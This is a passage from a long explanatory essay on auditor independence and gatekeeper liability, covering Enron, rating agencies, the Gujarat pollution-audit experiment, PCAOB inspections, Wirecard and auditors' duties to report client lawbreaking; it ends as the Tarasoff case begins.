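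Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron are the best-known test of this argument. The Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie*, citing the business law professor Robert Prentice, reports that Andersen earned $25 million a year for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, and expected the total to reach $100 million. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001, so a little over 0.5% of it came from Enron.

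On those figures, Easterbrook's argument looks sound. Suppose Andersen kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, expected Enron to pay the full $100 million a year for ten years, and would lose half its other business if caught. It would gain $200 million and risk losing about $9 billion, before any damages. Approving false accounts would be profitable only if the chance of being caught was below about 2 per cent.

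In its audit of Enron's 1997 accounts, Andersen proposed corrections of $51 million, which would have cut Enron's income for the year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), the Columbia law professor John Coffee said that the auditors had plenty of warning but withdrew their certificate only about a month before Enron failed.

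Andersen had also helped to design transactions that it later reviewed. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron while he was still responsible for protecting its interests. *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a set of course readings, reproduces part of the report of an inquiry commissioned by Enron's directors. The inquiry found that Andersen had provided "substantial services" in structuring and accounting for many of these deals. One arrangement was supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but it relied on the value of Enron's own shares. Notes from a directors' meeting recorded that the arrangement "does not transfer economic risk". The list of risks shown to the directors began with "accounting scrutiny" and included Andersen's review as one reason not to worry.

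Andersen's approval therefore misled investors and also reassured directors who might otherwise have asked harder questions. The firm would not let its staff give interviews, so the inquiry could not determine why Andersen had missed the failures in Enron's controls, and explanations of its conduct are partly inference.

Andersen did lose its reputation. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Its American workforce fell from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse confirms that an auditor can lose far more than one client is worth. It is weaker evidence that investors punish bad audits, because the criminal charge over documents sped it up.

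### The partner with one client

Easterbrook assumed that the partners would act in the firm's interest. But a large audit firm has thousands of employees, and a few of them decide what to tell each client. Prentice writes that the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, "essentially hung on the success of Enron".

A partner can gain by approving accounts that her firm should refuse to approve. The large firm with 200 other clients should refuse to approve the pump maker's accounts, because it expects to lose $17 million by approving them, compared with a gain of $3 million. Suppose it has 100 partners who share losses equally, and the partner in charge of the pump maker would lose $2 million in pay over her career if the client left. Her share of the firm's expected loss is $170,000. If exposure would also cost her $10 million through dismissal, the loss of her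 licence and perhaps prison, a 5 per cent chance of exposure adds $500,000. Approving the accounts therefore costs her $670,000 on average but saves her $2 million.

Robert Conway, a former audit partner quoted by the Project On Government Oversight, wrote that a partner's job security comes mainly from a "book of business", or list of clients. The organisation campaigns against the present system, but it also quotes the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which told regulators that no partner wants to lose a significant client. A firm can reduce the problem by having someone with no stake in the client review the partner's decision, but only if the firm is willing to overrule a partner who brings in a lot of money.

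The partner may also never do this calculation. Several researchers the organisation cites think self-interest biases people's judgement without their noticing. An auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely conclude that a doubtful figure is acceptable. This weakens every remedy that relies on penalties, because a larger penalty does not deter someone who believes the accounts are fair.

### What changed in the 1990s

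Audit partners had always depended on their clients, so that dependence alone cannot explain why more companies had to correct their published accounts in the late 1990s. Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* that approving managers' misconduct had become less risky and more profitable over the decade. The risk fell as investors' lawsuits became less of a threat after the *Central Bank* ruling of 1994 and a 1995 law that usually limited reckless auditors to their own share of the damages.

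Audit firms had more to gain from approving a client's conduct because they were selling much more consulting to the companies they audited. The consulting made each client more valuable and gave managers a quieter way to apply pressure. A company that dismisses its auditor has to report the change publicly, and investors may ask why. Until Congress restricted such work in 2002, a company could instead cancel a consulting contract without attracting attention.

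Coffee also thought that investors care less about gatekeepers when share prices are rising quickly, which gives auditors less reason to protect their reputations. Meanwhile, managers were receiving more of their pay in shares and share options, so they had more to gain from inflated profits. These explanations fit the timing, but so many things changed together that we cannot tell from Enron alone which mattered most.

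### Should gatekeepers insure investors?

Coffee and Partnoy both concluded that reputation was not enough, and both proposed a form of strict liability, under which a gatekeeper would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. An auditor would become something like an insurer of the accounts. Investors would no longer need to prove that an audit was careless or dishonest, and auditors could not avoid liability by showing that they had followed the proper procedures.

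Unlimited liability could bankrupt audit firms, so both scholars wanted a limit. Coffee would cap an auditor's liability at perhaps ten times the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Partnoy would make the auditor pay a percentage of whatever the company paid investors in a settlement or judgment. The law would set a minimum of perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, and the company and auditor could agree on a higher figure and publish it.

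If the pump maker paid its auditor $1 million a year and settled with investors for $20 million, the auditor would owe up to $10 million under Coffee's proposal. Under Partnoy's, it would owe $1 million if the rate were 5 per cent. Partnoy's original proposal counts only cash that the company pays, so if the pump maker were bankrupt and paid nothing, its auditor might owe nothing. Coffee's proposal would help investors more when they have nobody else to sue.

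Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, objected that Coffee's formula ignores how much harm a fraud does. He is right about large frauds, because once losses exceed the liability cap, an auditor has no further financial reason to keep them from growing. Even for Enron, the cap would have been only a few hundred million dollars. Partnoy also claimed that an auditor would owe a multiple of its revenue for a fraud that did $100 of harm. That does not fit his own description of Coffee's plan as a capped insurance policy, since an insurer pays only for the actual loss.

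Partnoy argued that the two plans would cost auditors about the same on average. One study of 1,240 American companies found an average audit fee of $1.3 million, so ten times the fee would be $13 million. The average securities settlement in 2002 was $24.3 million, and the minimum of 5 per cent would be only about $1.2 million. The plans would cost auditors similar amounts only if companies and auditors agreed on percentages well above that minimum.

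Coffee doubted that audit firms would compete by accepting more liability. With only four large firms left, they had little reason to. Managers might also prefer an auditor with little at stake, because it would be easier to persuade. Partnoy called this objection serious, and it was his main reason for proposing a legal minimum.

### Hamdani's objection

In *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003), the law professor Assaf Hamdani warned that strict liability could drive away honest clients. Gatekeepers who must pay for their clients' fraud will raise their fees, and if they cannot tell which clients are dishonest, they have to charge everyone for the average risk.

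Suppose an auditor has 100 clients, each paying $1 million, and five of them are committing fraud. Each fraud will cost the auditor $10 million. To recover the $50 million, it has to charge every client an extra $500,000, which raises the fee to $1.5 million. If 30 honest companies decide that a stock market listing is not worth the higher fee, the remaining 70 have to cover the same $50 million, and the fee rises to about $1.7 million. If 20 more leave, it reaches $2 million. The dishonest companies stay because a clean opinion is worth more to them.

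Higher fees can also do some good. Hamdani thought they could keep wrongdoers out of the market by making misconduct more expensive, as Langenbucher (2026) notes in *AI Gatekeepers*, a paper on who should check AI companies. This works only if gatekeepers can charge risky clients more than safe ones.

Partnoy accepted that auditors tend to charge for average risk, but thought they could often spot warning signs. Ernst & Young received warnings of an accounting scheme at its client HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light. Ernst & Young's partners could not confirm the fraud, but they could have charged more or accepted a smaller share of the liability. Coffee's cap makes charging more for risk harder, because each extra dollar in fees would raise the auditor's maximum liability by ten dollars.

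This answers Hamdani's worry about price but creates a problem for anyone who wants the auditor to be a public watchdog. An auditor who suspects fraud and raises its fee protects itself, but people go on buying the shares. Partnoy's plan would at least give them a clue, because the auditor's percentage would be public and an unusually low one would look suspicious. Still, Burger's watchdog is supposed to refuse a clean opinion, not just charge for the risk as an insurer can.

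### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans together and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The banks chose and paid the agencies that rated these securities. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave top grades to many securities that later proved nearly worthless, even though the agencies' famous names and thousands of clients had made them look like ideal gatekeepers.

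Having many clients did not protect the rating agencies as it protects the large audit firm in the table. That protection assumes that a gatekeeper caught giving false approval will lose its other clients. But the banks selling mortgage securities all wanted high ratings, so a reputation for leniency could attract business. Auditors can face the same temptation because managers, rather than investors, choose them. Langenbucher notes that it can be rational for gatekeepers to market themselves as flexible.

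The agencies also had less to lose than their fame suggested. Partnoy argued in 2001, seven years before the crisis, that scholars had been too quick to credit the agencies' success to reputation. Government rules often required banks, insurers and investment funds to hold bonds with good ratings from approved agencies. Partnoy called this advantage a regulatory licence. A borrower needed the rating to sell its bonds to these buyers, even if the buyers thought the agency was careless. The licence reduces *R* in the calculation because clients have to come back.

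Rating agencies also faced little threat of damages. An SEC rule exempted approved agencies from the liability that auditors face under section 11 when a company sells new securities. While house prices were rising, borrowers who could not afford their loans could refinance or sell, so bad ratings stayed hidden for years.

All this gave the agencies good reason to be lenient, but it does not prove that they knew the ratings were wrong. They may also have made honest mistakes about house prices, like the many banks that kept large amounts of the same securities and lost money on them.

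After the crisis, the EU made rating agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of its rules and required some borrowers to change agencies periodically. In the United States, Congress removed the section 11 exemption in July 2010. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for some bonds backed by loans, so issuers could not lawfully sell those bonds to the public. The SEC waived the requirement almost at once, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

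## Do rules on auditor independence work?

After Enron, Congress tried to remove some of the reasons auditors have for pleasing their clients, but it still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Researchers have found little measurable benefit from several of these rules. The best evidence that independence matters comes from a more drastic reform in India, where pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once they no longer depended on the factories they checked.

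### The American rules

Rule 2-01, the SEC's main rule on independence, starts with a general test. An accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge the client's accounts objectively and impartially. The rule's introduction, which Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* reproduces, calls for independence "both in fact and in appearance", and Burger had also worried about appearances.

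When applying the test, the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client, has the auditor checking its own work, or makes the auditor the client's manager or advocate. The rule also bans particular ties. For example, neither the partner in charge of the pump maker's audit nor her husband may own any shares in the company.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the SEC rules that followed it went further.

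| Rule | What it requires | Bias it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on consulting | The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its accounting software, value its assets or run its internal audit. Directors must approve tax work and other permitted services in advance. | Wanting to protect consulting fees, and reluctance to criticise one's own work |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave after five years and stay away for five. | Friendship with managers, and a career that depends on one client |
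| Cooling-off period | A member of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. | Hoping for a job |
| Appointment by the audit committee | Independent directors, not managers, hire, pay and oversee the auditor. | Fear that managers will dismiss an awkward auditor |
| Inspection | The PCAOB reviews audits every year at firms with more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years at smaller ones. | Expecting that nobody will notice poor work |

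Rotation changes the calculation for the partner who was tempted to approve the pump maker's false accounts. Approving them would cost her $670,000 on average and save her $2 million in pay. If she earns that $2 million evenly over ten years, each year is worth $200,000. With five years left before rotation, she still protects $1 million by approving. With three years left, she protects only $600,000, so she is better off refusing. But this assumes that her firm stops caring about the client once she rotates off the account. If her colleagues would blame her for losing the client, rotation helps much less.

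Having a committee of directors appoint the auditor has a similar weakness. The directors are supposed to represent shareholders, but they also hired the managers, and bad accounts embarrass them too.

The SEC relaxed some of its rules in 2020 without changing the general test. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) objected that the SEC had ignored whether audit firms were obeying the existing rules.

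### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to end the auditor's dependence on the plant.

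The scheme already had rules to keep auditors independent. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three consecutive years, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Measuring emissions properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

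The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed scheme and left the other 240 under the old one, for 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants under the old scheme reported paying.
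3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

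| | Old scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that were just below the limit on recheck | 19% | 14% |

Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but in 59 per cent of rechecks the plant was over it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

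Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. Because the same firms reported more truthfully where they no longer gained from lying, better auditors did not cause the change.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group influence the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

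The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator's penalties help explain why the rise was so small. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported honestly.

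The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant received the whole package. The one clue is that reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have contributed. They also thought the parts depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep attracting business despite the rechecks, and an auditor on too low a fee could not afford to take measurements.

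The experiment was too short to show whether auditors would eventually start bribing the people who rechecked them. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a set of accounts, because a second team can return to a chimney ten days later, while nobody can count in March the pumps that were in a warehouse in December. Because a company's auditor needs time to learn its books, Duflo and colleagues suggested that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year.

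### Biased without knowing it

An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading knew it was false. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that auditors of company accounts more often deceive themselves. Accounting involves many judgements, and someone who hopes for a particular answer tends to find the evidence for it more convincing.

In one experiment, students read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale and estimated its value. Some played the buyer or seller, and others played the auditor of one side. The seller's auditors gave higher values than the buyer's auditors. The gap remained when the researchers then asked for private estimates and offered money for accuracy, which suggests that the students believed their own biased figures.

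The same researchers gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another business that dealt with it. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounting.

These effects appeared without a real client or fee, so real money might produce a stronger bias. But real auditors work in teams, have reviewers and can be sued, which might weaken it. In an experiment that Ronald King published in 2002, people playing auditors became biased towards managers, but the bias disappeared when they belonged to a group that pressured its members to follow its norms. So an audit firm's culture may matter as much as its fees.

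If auditors' bias is unconscious, the remedy is to remove their stake in what the audit finds rather than raise the penalties. Duflo and colleagues described their experiment as a test of whether better incentives could overcome auditors' ties to clients. The auditors responded, but random assignment had removed those ties as well as changing the incentives, so their response is consistent with either unconscious or deliberate bias.

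### Consulting fees and rotation

Evidence on the specific American rules is weaker, because companies choose how much consulting to buy. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors made more use of accounting estimates to adjust their profits. A year later, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew re-examined the question, controlling better for company performance, and found no systematic evidence that consulting fees had compromised auditors.

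Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied more than a thousand financially distressed companies and found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a company might fail. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees auditors earned for designing accounting software or running internal audits, two services Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services, which Congress allowed, had fewer corrections.

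So the ban on consulting rests more on caution and appearances than on measured harm. These studies could still have missed some harm. False accounts that nobody discovers are never corrected, and an average over a thousand companies can hide serious trouble at a few large clients like Enron.

A study of partner rotation also found little effect. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used PCAOB data on a large number of American companies and reported in 2021 that audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed, and that new partners brought little benefit from a fresh look. But the law already removed these partners after five years, so the study cannot show how a partner would behave after 20 years with the same client.

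Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied the corrections that auditors in China demanded before companies published their accounts. They found that auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first year. Departing partners may have been more careful because someone else would soon see their work.

In 2002, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, not just partners, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it. One drawback of changing firms is that a new auditor knows less about the client. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a company than in later years. Some companies may have changed auditors because they were planning a fraud, so the study does not prove that inexperience with the client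 was the cause.

### What the inspectors find

The evidence for inspection is stronger. The PCAOB inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors who could expect an inspection warned more often that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. These differences did not exist before inspections began.

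The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the rate of Part I.A deficiencies, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the rates for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) up to 2024, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest.

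| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 the deficiency rate was 5 per cent at Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent at PwC and 13 per cent at KPMG. The two next-largest firms did much worse, with 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspects, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46 per cent of audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

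A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were false, so the 39 per cent is not the share of audited accounts that were false. An auditor who never checked the pump maker's warehouse has done a deficient audit even if every pump was there. Inspectors also concentrate on the audits and parts of audits that they expect to be difficult. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), which covers the firm that Arthur Young became part of, shows that inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits this way. In 2024 they had also chosen 48 this way, and they found deficiencies in 17 of them, or 35 per cent. They found deficiencies in one of the other 16 audits that year, 12 of which they had picked at random.

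Only one of EY's 18 deficient audits in 2024 led the company to correct its financial statements. The other 17 sets of accounts may still have been wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files and what the company has published, but not the company's own books, so they often cannot tell. For the same reason, a clean inspection does not prove that accounts are accurate.

### Did audits improve, or did the inspectors relax?

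EY's deficiency rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement in 2025 at about 1 in 14,000. Anthropic's AI model Claude calculated that figure, and Kramer checked it. If earlier progress had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent instead of 8.

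Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this is speculation. Firms can challenge a draft report in private, and the four final reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The law keeps the process secret, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the published reports. His doubts get slight support from a 2025 survey in which audit regulators around the world reported a small rise in problems, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

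The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the measure did not pass the Senate. The SEC then replaced most of the PCAOB's board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million and provides for a smaller workforce (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025).

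Penalties had already become rarer. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 cases over audits before its previous chair left in July and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026). More than 98 per cent of the year's $17.6 million in fines came under that chair.

In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It is too early to know whether these units will bring more cases.

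The SEC is also reviewing its independence rules. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, another former EY partner, denied at a conference in June that the aim was to weaken them, saying "nothing could be further from the truth" (Thomson Reuters, *SEC chief accountant Hohl dispels rumors of weakening auditor independence rules*, 2026).

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's leading share index in 2018 and collapsed in June 2020. It had reported holding €1.9 billion in bank accounts in the Philippines, but the money did not exist. EY had audited the company for about a decade and approved its accounts every year until it refused to sign those for 2019.

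European law already restricted consulting by auditors, banned them from owning shares in their clients and required partners to rotate. The known failures in EY's work were mostly in how it gathered evidence. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums that Wirecard claimed to have there. EY relied instead on documents from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the money. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud of 1938, American auditors had learned to write to a client's customers. Taking the same precaution with the bank might have exposed Wirecard years earlier.

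In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar businesses.

An auditor with no shares in a client and no consulting contract can still be careless or too trusting. It can also want to keep the client, because the rules still let clients pay their auditors, as Wirecard paid EY. Nobody outside EY can be sure how much carelessness, misplaced trust and the wish to keep the client each contributed to its failure to catch the fraud at Wirecard.

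### Is client payment tolerable?

Defenders of the present system reply that somebody has to pay for audits, and that client payment does little harm if standards are clear, inspectors check the work and bad auditors face lawsuits. Evidence from Gujarat gives this view some support, because the old scheme there combined client payment with almost no checking. The regulator made only a cursory review of the reports it received. Lamoreaux's comparison suggests that inspection can improve audits even when clients pay for them.

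But American inspection is weaker than the rechecks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges returned to the plant and measured the pollution again. PCAOB inspectors mostly read the auditor's own files. Auditors are also not always liable to the people who rely on their work. In New York, the pump maker's bank and supplier could not recover their losses from a careless auditor. If inspectors also become more lenient, the case for letting clients pay their auditors will be much weaker.

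Paying auditors from a common fund would protect them from their clients but leave them dependent on whoever ran the fund. The PCAOB is already funded this way. Public companies and brokerages must pay it a levy, and a company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its share. But the SEC controls the total, and it cut the levy by 18.4 per cent for 2026, to $306 million, according to CFO Dive.

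## When must a professional break a client's confidence to protect others?

The auditor of a US public company must report a client's lawbreaking to the SEC only if it materially affects the accounts and the company's directors have failed to deal with it. Even then, the auditor does not have to tell investors what it found. Therapists, engineers and lawyers also learn secrets whose disclosure could protect others, and their duties to disclose them differ widely.

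### Section 10A, step by step

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, in the same law that limited the damages reckless auditors usually pay. Suppose the pump maker's auditor discovers that the company paid $6 million in bribes to win an irrigation contract and recorded them as consulting fees. The U.S. Code lays down five steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it affects the accounts, including any fines or damages the company might have to pay. An illegal act can be a breach of any law, however small its effect on the accounts.
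2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs the appropriate managers and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions to the full board if three conditions hold. The act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior managers nor the board have taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify resigning or giving something other than a standard opinion.
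4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can resign instead of staying on, but it must still send the report.

If the pump maker's board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If it does not, the auditor must do so by the end of Wednesday.

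The earlier steps have no fixed deadline. A board that hires lawyers to investigate the bribes can argue for months that it is taking timely action, and the auditor has to judge when the action is no longer timely.

The requirement of a material effect in step 3 also excludes some serious wrongdoing. If the pump maker illegally dumped solvent near a village well and expected to pay only $200,000 in fines and damages, the auditor would have to tell the audit committee. But the effect on the accounts would probably be too small to require a report to the SEC, no matter how badly the solvent harmed the villagers.

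Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the findings in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

These reports stay confidential, like the SEC's other investigative records. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) describes them as an early warning for its investigators and argues that they also help investors, because companies are unlikely to publish anything that contradicts what the SEC has already received. But someone who buys the pump maker's shares on Thursday may know nothing about the bribes.

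### How often auditors use it

The SEC had received only 29 reports by May 2003, more than seven years after the rule took effect, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's investigative office. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business.

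John Dingell, the congressman who requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter that the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats published. The numbers have not risen much since. The SEC puts the average at about five reports a year over 29 years.

The AICPA, the accountants' institute, told GAO that reports are rare mainly because directors act once an auditor brings them a problem. If so, the threat of a report is getting directors to act. The SEC likewise thinks section 10A gives auditors leverage over managers. A pump maker that dismisses the people who paid the bribes and corrects its accounts may never need to file a notice.

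But auditors may also be missing illegal acts, or avoiding the conclusion that would oblige them to report. The SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in the year before GAO's review, and roughly 140 of them involved accounting or auditing. Auditors and companies had sent it 23 reports over the previous three and a half years. Many of those 140 cases would not have met section 10A's conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how many reports were missing, but it does suggest that the SEC learns about most accounting problems in other ways.

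By May 2003 the SEC had also brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

### Resigning and withdrawing an opinion

An auditor can resign without having found anything illegal, for example because it no longer trusts the company's managers. The company must then announce the change within four business days on Form 8-K, which American companies use for important news between regular reports. The deadline was five business days when GAO wrote.

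The company must state whether, during the last two financial years, it disagreed with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. As GAO explains, the company must also disclose certain warnings from the auditor, including that the company's controls could not produce reliable accounts, that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it, or that the auditor had unresolved doubts about accounts already published. The company must ask the auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements, and must file that letter too.

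These rules make it harder, but not impossible, for an auditor and a company to part quietly. If the pump maker's auditor resigns because it vaguely suspects the managers are dishonest, and it never warned the company, the form may contain only the resignation and its date. Investors also see notices of many harmless changes of auditor. The SEC received about 2,800 notices in the 2002 financial year, about half from companies that had to replace Arthur Andersen.

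Withdrawing an opinion sends a much clearer signal. Suppose the auditor gave the pump maker a clean opinion in February and learns about the bribes in June. Under the PCAOB's AS 2905, the auditor must consider whether the bribes would have changed its opinion and whether people are still relying on that opinion. If both are true, it should advise the company to tell those people about the bribes. If the company refuses, the auditor must notify the company, the regulators and the people it knows are relying on the opinion that no one should rely on it any longer.

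The auditor should describe the effect on the accounts as precisely as it can, without commenting on anyone's motives. The company must also announce on Form 8-K, within four business days, that investors should not rely on the earlier accounts. The auditor's duty arises because it originally invited people to rely on its opinion, so it protects those who might trust the February accounts but not the villagers whose well is polluted.

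### The international standard

Accountants in many other countries follow a code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Since July 2017 the code has included a standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). IESBA spent six years consulting on it.

NOCLAR covers more kinds of harm than the last steps of section 10A. It applies to laws that directly affect the accounts and to laws that are fundamental to the client's business. IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2019), a guide by the board's staff, cites emissions rules for a car manufacturer and licensing rules for a food manufacturer as examples. An accountant who learns of or suspects a breach must respond, but the code does not require accountants to look for breaches. They can ignore trivial matters, such as a tax return that narrowly misses its deadline.

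An auditor normally raises the problem with managers and directors first. If they do not respond properly, the auditor considers whether to withdraw or tell a public authority. IESBA explains that the standard allows auditors to tell an authority in certain situations despite their ethical duty of confidentiality, but CPA Australia, an accountants' professional body, notes that it does not require them to. An accountant who expects an imminent breach to cause substantial harm to investors, employees or the public can go to the authority immediately, according to IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 9 of 12 NOCLAR for PAPPs*.

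The code cannot protect an accountant from being sued. IESBA's staff write that an accountant may decide to breach a confidentiality clause in a client's contract to follow the code. Whether a court would then protect the accountant depends on the country. The staff suggest adding a sentence to the contract in advance that makes confidentiality subject to the accountant's duties under the code. Some countries forbid the disclosure, and there the law overrides the code.

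In 2023 the PCAOB proposed that American auditors do more to identify breaches of law that could materially affect a client's accounts. Investor groups supported the idea, but audit firms criticised it. In November 2024 the board stopped trying to finish the rule that year, according to Ho's *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (2024). It reopened the question in June 2026, according to Ho's *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026). In November 2026 the staff were still developing a project plan, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

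### Therapists after Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians tried to persuade Poddar to stay in therapy and to commit him to a hospital, and they told the police. In the words of *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, they "had done everything but warn the victim". Campus police briefly detained Poddar and released him. He never went back to therapy, and in October he killed Tarasoff.

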